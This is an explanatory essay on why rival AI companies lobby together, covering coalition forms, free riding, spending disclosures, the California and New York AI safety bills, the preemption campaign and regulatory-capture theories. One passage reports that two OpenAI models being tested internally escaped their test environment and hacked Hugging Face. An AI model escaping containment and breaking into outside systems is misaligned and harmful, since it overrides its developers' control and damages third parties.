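# Why rival AI companies lobby together, and what it shows about their interests and safety promises

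## What joint lobbying is and why rivals pay for it

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow their work down together. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging an illegal agreement between competitors (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

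All four are frontier AI companies, meaning they train AI models at or near the most capable level. They compete for the same customers and researchers, but they often act together in politics. A coalition here means any arrangement, however brief, in which competing companies press government together or make a joint public commitment. Joint lobbying is coalition activity that aims to change what government does. It is common in most industries, though a little odd, because a company that pays to win a favourable law usually helps its rivals too.

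### The forms it takes

Co-signing a letter is the easiest way for companies to act together. It takes some staff time, and only the risk of embarrassment keeps a company from later doing the opposite. A company can sign a letter in favour of a bill while its own lobbyists ask Congress to remove the strictest clause.

A trade association represents its member companies to government. Members pay yearly dues, which fund a permanent staff. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, both belong to the Data Center Coalition, along with several large technology companies, as Tanglis and O'Grady found in *Generative Influence* (2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen. Membership commits a company to little beyond the dues. A company that loses an argument inside the association can still lobby for its own view, or leave.

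Companies can also file jointly with a court or an agency. In court they usually file an amicus brief, which someone who is not a party to the case submits to influence the ruling. The signers split the lawyers' fees. A brief commits a company somewhat more than a letter does, because it puts a legal argument on the record under the company's name, and opponents can quote it years later. Agencies have their own processes for joint input. Tanglis and O'Grady describe how a consulting firm run by a former chairman of the federal energy regulator represents the Data Center Coalition in the stakeholder process at PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC.

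The large sums go to elections, often through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates. By February 2026, the super PAC Leading the Future was advertising a fund of $125 million, compared with $65 million for Meta's and $20 million for one that Anthropic backs, according to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). Donors cannot get this money back, but giving it does not commit them to any future conduct.

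In a technical forum, companies work on a shared problem instead of asking for something. The main one in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on AI safety. Members pay fees, contribute engineers' time, and have to be somewhat willing to tell competitors what they have learned about the dangers of their own models. They hold each other to these contributions only through the terms of membership.

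Companies also make voluntary commitments with a government, such as the White House accord of September 2026. These are public promises that no law compels a company to make or keep. Signing costs almost nothing, but keeping the promise can cost more than anything else on this list if it means delaying a product. That difference is a good reason to look at a company's conduct before giving it credit for signing.

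### Who is speaking

The September case fits none of these forms neatly. Amodei wrote an essay, and the other three men replied in public. The plaintiffs say this amounted to coordination between the companies, and they cite a July 2026 statement as further evidence.

That statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. The signatures don't commit any company to a budget or release schedule, and an employee may even sign to persuade an employer that disagrees.

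A chief executive's statement is better evidence of what a company will do than another employee's, because the chief executive can give the orders. It is still weaker evidence than a commitment made in the company's name with checkable terms. It is safest to attribute each statement only to the people who signed it.

An executive's political donations are also distinct from the company's. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, and are among the biggest funders of Leading the Future, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The Brockmans gave their own money, but a senator facing reelection may not distinguish it from OpenAI's.

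### Free riding

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson described the basic difficulty with joint lobbying. A law that helps an industry helps every company in it, including those that did nothing to get it passed. Preemption is when a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress preempted state AI laws, a company that had spent nothing on the campaign would escape those laws just as fully as one that had spent millions. Enjoying a benefit that others paid for is called free riding, and Olson argued that if everybody tries it, nobody gets the benefit.

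Suppose winning a rule costs $30 million and four companies would gain from it. Company A would gain $40 million, B $25 million, C $20 million and D $10 million. A will pay the whole bill, because it still comes out $10 million ahead. The other three free-ride, gaining $55 million between them without paying. B comes out $25 million ahead, more than A, even though the rule is worth less to B.

If the four companies' gains were instead $25 million, $25 million, $20 million and $15 million, the total would be $85 million. That is far more than the $30 million cost, but no company gains enough to pay it alone. If they split the cost evenly, at $7.5 million each, all four profit. However, any two of them gain enough to cover the cost, so each company can hope that two others will pay. If all four hold out for that, the rule fails and they miss out on a combined net gain of $55 million.

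In real lobbying, money improves the chance of getting a rule passed but doesn't guarantee it. This probably makes companies more likely to pull out. If $30 million guaranteed success and the group had exactly that much, a company that pulled out would know it had made the effort fail. But since each extra million improves the odds only slightly, every company can tell itself that its share would hardly matter.

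An association can limit free riding by collecting dues before anyone knows what the next fight will be about. It can also offer members-only benefits, such as early information or a say in what the industry asks for. Olson used such benefits to explain how large groups hold together. Free riding is also harder in an industry with five or six serious competitors, because everyone can see who has not paid.

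A coalition also lets its members share expertise. Lobbyists write background documents, draft legislation and supply expert testimony, and member companies can pay for this work together instead of each paying for it separately.

Rivals also pay for joint lobbying because a request from a coalition looks more broadly supported than one from a single company such as Meta. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which launched in November 2025, includes Meta, Microsoft and Google, but also ExxonMobil, the electricity company Duke Energy and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its two chairs are a former senator elected as a Democrat and a former Republican congressman.

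A coalition can also let companies lobby for something unpopular without using their own names. Data centers became unpopular during 2026, so a company that wants more of them may prefer to ask through a group with a bland name. The Data Center Coalition's lobbying spending rose from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The timing fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with members having more at stake.

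### When companies lobby together and when alone

*Competition and political organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2012) found that companies in more competitive US industries lobbied together on trade policy, while those in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the output, lobbied alone. If free riding were the only factor, we would expect the opposite, because companies facing the fiercest competition have the most reason to let a rival pay.

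They used the reports that lobbyists must file with Congress, matched 3,448 lobbying clients to industries, and calculated how much of each industry's lobbying money came from individual firms rather than associations in 1999 to 2001. In most industries, one of the two accounted for more than 90 percent of the spending. Individual firms did so in roughly 40 to 55 percent of industries, depending on the sample, and associations in 15 to 20 percent. The other factor that mattered was how easily buyers can swap one firm's product for another's. Going from medium or high substitutability to low raised the individual firms' share by 18 to 27.5 percentage points in the underlying statistical estimate. The observed share, which cannot go below zero or above one, rose by only 3.6 to 5.7 points.

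To explain this, Bombardini and Trebbi built a model with two domestic firms, each facing a foreign rival that sells an exact copy of its product. A tariff on the copy lets the domestic firm charge more. Write T for a tariff on the whole industry's products and t for an extra tariff on one firm's own product. The firm can then price at T + t above its costs, so its profit before lobbying expenses is

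profit = (T + t) × Q

where Q is the quantity it sells. The firm can lobby alone for t, or join the other domestic firm and lobby for T.

Winning t raises the margin on each sale, but it also makes the product more expensive than the other domestic firm's, so some buyers leave and Q shrinks. If the two products are nearly the same, so many buyers leave that t is hardly worth having. T avoids this problem because it raises both prices at once. But the firms free ride when lobbying for T. Each considers only its own gain when deciding how much to contribute, so the association asks for less protection than the two firms would jointly want. When the products are unrelated, lobbying alone is more profitable. That advantage shrinks steadily as the products become more alike, and past a certain point the firms do better lobbying together, despite the free riding.

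The two findings give opposite predictions for frontier AI. Because there are few suppliers, they should mostly lobby alone. But their products look like fairly close substitutes, at least for a customer choosing between chatbot subscriptions, so they should lobby together more. The subjects that companies report lobbying on suggest that both factors matter. Axios reported that in the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic lobbied on defence procurement and acceptable use policy, the central issues in its dispute with the Pentagon, while OpenAI lobbied on copyright and cloud computing. No rival was likely to lobby on Anthropic's behalf in that dispute. Meta and Google both lobbied on children's online safety bills, which would apply to both companies. This fits earlier survey work, cited by Bombardini and Trebbi, which found that firms that lobby jointly do so mostly for general laws.

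This evidence is limited because the data concern tariffs, are about 25 years old, and compare industries without showing what happens when a single industry becomes more concentrated. The model also leaves out a possibility that matters a good deal for AI, which is that a firm could ask government to put a burden on the other domestic firm. In the model, a firm can only ask for protection for itself or for everyone.

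### How much they spend

Federal disclosures for 2026 show the big companies spending mostly under their own names. The table gives the sums in millions of dollars. Axios is the main source for the company figures, with those for the second quarter taken from its *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Amazon's second-quarter figure instead comes from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The figures for TechNet and NetChoice, two technology trade associations, come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

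| | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.36 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | n/a | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Data Center Coalition | 0.42 | n/a |
| TechNet | n/a | 0.44 |
| NetChoice | n/a | 0.06 |

Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, and its spending more than quadrupled over the following year. According to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, 11 technology companies and their leading associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, up 10 percent from the year before. Issue One also counted 324 lobbyists working in the second quarter for Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, including 31 at outside firms that represented at least two of the six. Sharing lobbying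 firms makes it easier for rivals to know what the others are asking for, but it does not prove that they coordinate.

Meta again spent the most on lobbying among the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, and AI labs talked to Washington about antitrust, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million, so the two groups evidently count different things. Their figures also differ from Axios's in places. For example, Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet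 in the second quarter, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google. The upward trend is clear, but the exact amounts are less certain.

By Issue One's figures, TechNet and NetChoice together spent $500,000 in the second quarter, equal to less than 3 percent of the roughly $18.7 million that the six companies spent. Associations look more important when lobbyists are counted instead of dollars. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, or 26 percent of the total, worked on AI at some point in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce, a general business association, employed the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63. The Information Technology Industry Council, another association, had 45, as many as Google. These people also lobby on many other subjects, so the Chamber's 91 should not be counted as full-time AI lobbyists.

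### What the disclosures leave out

Some of the money that companies pay for joint lobbying is reported twice. Under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009), an organisation that pays dues to an association must find out what portion the association spends on lobbying. The law firm Wiley explains in *Congress Updates LDA Guidance* (2010) that companies must report that portion in the quarter in which they pay the dues. Mondaq's *First Quarter Lobbying Disclosures Incorporating Trade Association Dues* gives an example with dues of $150,000, of which 60 percent is tax deductible as an ordinary business expense. The other 40 percent, $60,000, is the lobbying share, which the company includes in its own total. The association reports that money again when it spends it. A sum that adds companies and associations together, like Issue One's $41.8 million, therefore probably counts some dollars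 twice. A company's own figure also includes some joint lobbying that outsiders can't separate out.

Other spending never appears in lobbying disclosures. Wiley notes that the law generally does not cover grassroots activity, meaning campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators. Advice and public relations work can also go unreported. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence company that uses Forbes Tate Partners for its AI messaging. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so those fees are not public. Bloomberg Government also found that lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, but that figure is approximate because lobbyists do not have to break down their income by subject.

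Membership is also partly hidden. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a coalition's lobbyists must name a backer only if it contributes more than $5,000 and takes an active part in running the lobbying. Occasional informal comments on strategy do not count as active participation. A company that pays its dues and sits quietly in general meetings can therefore support a campaign without being named in the filing.

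The worst gap for understanding motives, though, is that a company must list the subjects it lobbied on but not which side it took. Two rivals can report lobbying on the same bill even if one supports it and the other opposes it. POGO notes that the companies' positions on regulation vary, with some favouring more oversight. Spending figures therefore show that AI companies care a great deal about federal policy, but not which policies they want.

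There are three main explanations for why rival AI companies lobby together. The first is that they want weaker rules, and pool their money and expertise to bring about regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated companies instead of the public. The second is that they back rules that burden competitors more than themselves, which economists call raising rivals' costs. The likely losers are smaller companies and the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The third is that they want to show restraint, but any company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

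## The view that companies unite to weaken regulation

The simplest explanation for joint lobbying is that AI companies want fewer and weaker rules. Four campaign groups that want binding AI laws hold some version of this view: Issue One, Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

People who hold this view start with political spending. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* estimates that large technology companies have spent at least $653 million to win favour with President Trump and Republicans. The Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* links that spending to the goal of a federal ban on state AI laws. It names Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies pushing for the ban, but not Anthropic.

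The groups also distrust voluntary commitments. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including the other three, argued that such promises cover only what the companies allow. They asked for mandatory standards and independent audits, and urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

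Industry associations matter to this argument because a company can tell the public that it favours regulation while an association it helps fund opposes each bill that would impose it. If the argument is right, we would expect associations to oppose bills that turn the companies' safety promises into law, legislators to weaken those bills in the places the associations objected to, and member companies to mostly stay quiet about it. California is the best place to check this, because its legislative committees publish who registered for and against each bill.

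### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. If a model caused deaths or other serious harm, its developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

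Wiener argued that the bill only put into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*. The trade associations still opposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Consumer Technology Association among the opponents, but no frontier AI companies.

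The table shows the positions that three associations with frontier AI companies as members took on SB 1047 and on SB 53, which followed a year later.

| Association | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | AI companies among its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Business Software Alliance | Opposed unless amended | Opposed | Microsoft, OpenAI |
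| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | Amazon, Google |

The memberships in the last two rows date from August 2025. TechNet's *Member Announcements* show that OpenAI and Anthropic joined before another group of members, who joined on 1 October 2024 according to Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024). Both companies were therefore members by the time of SB 53, but they may have joined too late to influence TechNet's position on SB 1047.

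In 2024, though, the companies also lobbied openly in their own names, not just through their associations. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and that Meta warned the bill could make California a bad place to develop AI. OpenAI argued that regulation should come from the federal government. According to Ghaffary (2024), OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz both had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, supported the bill.

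Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Its main request was that they remove "broad pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to act against a developer before anything had gone wrong. The legislature then narrowed that power and dropped the plan for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) described the result as halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's own version. Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but that the company was not certain. He still objected to the short deadlines for reporting incidents and to the whistleblower protections, which he considered too broad.

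Those concessions did not satisfy the associations. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight organisations, including the Chamber of Progress, complained that some of the bill's requirements went further than the European Union's AI Act. The bill passed the state Senate 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it applied strict standards to large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The California Chamber of Commerce had made much the same argument on behalf of a coalition of associations. The overlap suggests the lobbying may have worked, although Newsom could easily have reached this objection on his own.

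### SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was much less demanding than his first. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers decide what the plan contains. According to Anthropic's letter of support, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted similar practices. Opposing SB 53 therefore meant opposing a legal duty to do roughly what the leading companies already did voluntarily.

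The associations still opposed SB 53. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Newsom in August to veto it and four other bills. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wrote jointly that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days for companies to correct a violation before being punished.

The Business Software Alliance (2025) sent the most detailed objections on 21 August, two weeks before legislators rewrote the bill. Comparing its letter with the September text gives a rough idea of what the opposition won.

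| Objection in August 2025 | September text |
|---|---|
| Outside audits from 2030 are premature | No audits |
| "Dangerous capability" is too broad a test | No longer a separate test |
| Any unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as an incident | Counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| A 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is unreasonable | Deadline stays |
| The bill regulates models instead of risky uses | Approach stays |

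Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. It is usually hard to show that lobbying caused such changes, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that these were meant "to address opposition concerns". Some of the changes may still have been reasonable, since an employee who opens the wrong file by accident probably shouldn't trigger a report to the state.

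At least one of the changes may have mattered within a year. In the August text, losing control of a model counted as a reportable incident if it caused death, injury or damage to property. The September text dropped property damage. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not require OpenAI to report the hack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The August wording might have covered the hack if breaking into computer systems counts as damage to property.

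The companies said less in public about SB 53 than about SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI did not register positions with the committee. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were mostly making their case in Wiener's office instead of in newspaper articles. This private lobbying is closer to the behaviour the campaign groups describe.

OpenAI sent Newsom a public letter that neither endorsed nor opposed SB 53 by name. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company could then have met its duties under state law by signing a voluntary agreement. The final bill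 adopted a small part of this proposal by letting state officials accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of SB 53's reporting rules, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict.

Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and only then did OpenAI support it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The bill resembled SB 53, but it gave developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report incidents, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline but lowers the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

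The trade associations' role is harder to trace in New York than in California. The new maximum fine is the same as SB 53's. The industry would want that, but Hochul may also have simply wanted the two states' laws to match. OpenAI has since backed the New York law and a similar one in Illinois, even though both are stricter than California's.

### The campaign for preemption

Fighting bills state by state is expensive, and a single federal law could override all the state laws. In their March 2025 comments on the White House's planned AI strategy, OpenAI and Google each asked for relief from state laws on frontier AI. Both cited competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

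Abiri argues that this reasoning fails even if national security is all that matters. Removing safeguards might give a few months' lead, but AI capabilities spread too quickly for the lead to last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The danger from weaker safeguards would outlast the lead. This is a good objection to giving up safety rules for speed, but it is weaker against a company that wants equally strict federal rules.

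In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, with no federal safety standard to replace the state laws. The trade body INCOMPAS lobbied for the moratorium. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and none of the four would comment, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*, which drew on Financial Times reporting.

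The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, which appears to concern the moratorium, includes Google and Meta alongside TechNet, NetChoice and the US Chamber of Commerce. It does not include Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times that June. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were still lobbying the White House and Congress. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a new AI framework and a bill, the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes Meta, Microsoft, TechNet and INCOMPAS.

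In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that did some of what Congress had refused to do. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and made some federal grants depend on states avoiding AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the companies still needed Congress to act. The order's plan for federal legislation would leave states free to regulate child safety, their own use of AI, and most matters involving data centers.

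The campaign continued through 2026 with a somewhat different request. In January, a coalition organised by the conservative group Americans for Prosperity asked for temporary preemption while Congress worked out a national framework. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a federal proposal that OpenAI welcomed. But by early December, Congress had not overridden the state laws, and New York was registering developers for RAISE, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

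The companies do not all want the same kind of preemption. Google and Meta appear willing to accept preemption without a federal standard, since that is what the moratorium offered. Amazon and Microsoft helped fund an association that wanted the same thing, but this is weaker evidence of their own views. Anthropic would prefer federal rules but supports state laws until federal rules exist.

OpenAI has moved the furthest. In 2025 it offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government and wanted relief from state laws. By July 2026, Lehane was calling for a national law with required audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). Until that law passes, he wants states to copy one another's laws, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". He also warned states against adding much beyond a short list of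 core requirements. OpenAI still wants to limit state regulation, but the Tech Oversight Project's phrase "blanket AI preemption" no longer describes its position well.

### The AI Infrastructure Coalition

The AI Infrastructure Coalition works on the rules for permission to build, which preemption would mostly leave in place. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) lists 15 members, including only three frontier AI companies and five electricity companies. The coalition's executive director, Brian O. Walsh, previously ran the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC that helps elect Republicans to the House.

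The coalition presents itself as a national campaign for American jobs and for winning the AI race against China, but some of its work is much more local. *When a big-time politician walks into a local zoning battle* (Plautz and Snider, 2025) describes how former senator Kyrsten Sinema, one of the coalition's two chairs, has become involved in disputes over whether communities should allow new data centers, which has annoyed some local politicians.

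This supports the view that companies unite against regulation, but only in a limited sense. A company could want both fewer obstacles to building data centers and strict safety tests for the models it trains in them. The membership also suggests that shared costs unite the group more than shared views about AI. ExxonMobil and Duke Energy have no obvious reason to care whether a developer must report incidents within 72 hours, but they would gain from selling energy to data centers.

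### Europe

Much of the campaign to delay the EU's AI Act came from European companies. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. Rules for general-purpose AI models took effect that August anyway. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, so the companies may have had some influence there.

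In July 2025, the Commission also published a code of practice that gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies whether or not a company signs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

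Refusing together to sign the code would have put more pressure on the Commission than one refusal did, which suggests that the companies did not just want the weakest possible rules. But signing is weak evidence that a company welcomed the rules. Mistral signed the code in the same month that it asked for the pause, and Google signed while warning that the Act could slow down AI in Europe. Lehane used OpenAI's plan to sign as a reason for California to exempt the company from state rules.

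### What fifty sets of rules would cost

The companies' best defence is that differing state laws are expensive to comply with, whether or not each one is sensible. State legislators introduced about 800 AI bills in the first ten weeks of 2025. Most bills never become law, but a company that operates nationally has to track them all and then work out how the ones that pass fit together. Small companies suffer most because they have fewer lawyers. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) argues that temporary preemption would protect startups' ability to compete and attract investment.

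The argument that differing state laws burden startups is a serious one for laws about how businesses use AI, such as in hiring or lending. A startup with ten employees could easily face different duties in several states. The argument is much weaker for frontier safety laws, which are the ones the AI companies' associations fought in California. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it barely affects startups.

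The frontier laws also differ less than "patchwork" suggests. Lehane himself wrote in July 2026 that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on the core elements. Where the laws differ, a company can often comply with all of them by following the strictest. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, though it still has to deal with two agencies and two definitions of an incident. For a company with billions in revenue, that extra work is a weak reason to abolish both laws.

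A stronger version of the defence is that, although three similar laws are manageable, the next ten states could write incompatible ones. This is a good reason to want a federal standard that overrides state laws, but it doesn't justify a ten-year ban on state laws without such a standard.

### Whether members object

The companies can also reply that an association does not speak for every member. The Chamber of Progress says this openly. Its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, according to the National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* profile, and it does not claim to represent any of them individually. A company might join for help with taxes or immigration and disagree with the association about AI safety. If so, we would expect some members to object publicly, and perhaps leave, when the association opposes something they support.

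Anthropic in effect objected to TechNet's position by endorsing SB 53 in its own name while TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Legislators could see both positions in the same committee document. But Anthropic did not mention TechNet or respond to its arguments in the letter, as the committee reproduced it, and does not appear to have left TechNet over the dispute. If Anthropic was still paying dues, it was helping to fund lobbying against a bill it wanted to pass.

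OpenAI also disagreed with its associations, though less visibly. TechNet and its allies complained that SB 53 exempted smaller developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. A month earlier, OpenAI's Lehane had asked Newsom to exempt them. The Business Software Alliance, which listed OpenAI as a member, opposed outside audits in August 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI was supporting California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

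For the campaign groups, OpenAI's change of mind is the hardest evidence to explain. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, a change that would have come closer to covering its own recent accident. A company that only wanted weaker rules would not do this. Critics, however, brought up the companies' past lobbying. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on the bill, welcomed the request but found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

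The timing doesn't settle OpenAI's motive. The Hugging Face hack could have changed its executives' minds about the risks, or shown them that stricter rules were coming anyway and that it was better to help write them. Whether OpenAI asks the Business Software Alliance and TechNet to stop opposing mandatory audits would be a useful sign, because a company gives up little by supporting a bill in public if its associations are still working to defeat it.

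Google's and Meta's conduct is better evidence for the campaign groups' view. Both companies openly objected to SB 1047, took no registered position on the milder SB 53, and supported a moratorium that would have blocked both bills. Neither publicly disagreed with the associations that opposed SB 53. Both spend millions of dollars each quarter on lobbying, so they probably knew what those associations were doing, though their silence could mean they were indifferent.

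## The view that companies unite to shut out competitors

On this view, the large AI companies back regulation because it keeps out startups, foreign developers and the makers of open-weight models. OpenAI's support for stricter AI laws in 2026 is hard to explain if the companies only want weak ones. It makes more sense if strict rules would hurt other companies more than they hurt OpenAI.

### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

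The economist George Stigler gave the classic version of this argument in 1971. He described regulation as something "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry can offer politicians votes and money, and ask them in return to keep out newcomers or hold back a substitute product. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete.

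Regulatory capture therefore doesn't always produce lax rules. A captured regulator can be very strict, as long as the strictness falls on somebody else.

In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can gain even from a rule that it has to obey itself. If the rule raises its rivals' costs, they have to charge more or sell less, and the company can then raise its own price. It comes out ahead, provided it keeps its customers, when

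rise in price > rise in its own cost per unit

This is safer than trying to bankrupt a rival by selling at a loss, because the company doesn't have to lose money first and benefits even if the rival survives.

If a rule costs every AI company $20 million a year in audits, lawyers and testing staff, a company with $68 billion in yearly revenue could recover the cost by raising prices about 0.03 percent. A company with $50 million in revenue would have to raise prices 40 percent. It can't do that while competing with the larger company, so it will probably close or never enter the market.

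This result depends on the cost being a fixed amount. If the rule instead cost every company 1 percent of revenue, the large one would pay $680 million and the small one $500,000, and neither would gain an advantage. Delays also cost large companies more. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, a 30-day delay would cost about $820 million in sales.

Also in 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle explained why such rules often have sincere supporters. His example was laws that ban selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support them for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because legal shops have to close. The two groups don't need to meet, and a politician can please both while publicly giving only the Baptists' reasons.

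In AI, the Baptists would be researchers who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be companies that want fewer competitors. But an AI executive can easily have both motives. So a company's argument for a safety rule isn't necessarily insincere or wrong just because the company would profit from the rule.

### Who makes the accusation

The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in a June 2023 essay, casting some AI executives as bootleggers who wanted the government to protect them from startups and open-source competitors. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and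 blamed the company for state laws he thought were damaging startups.

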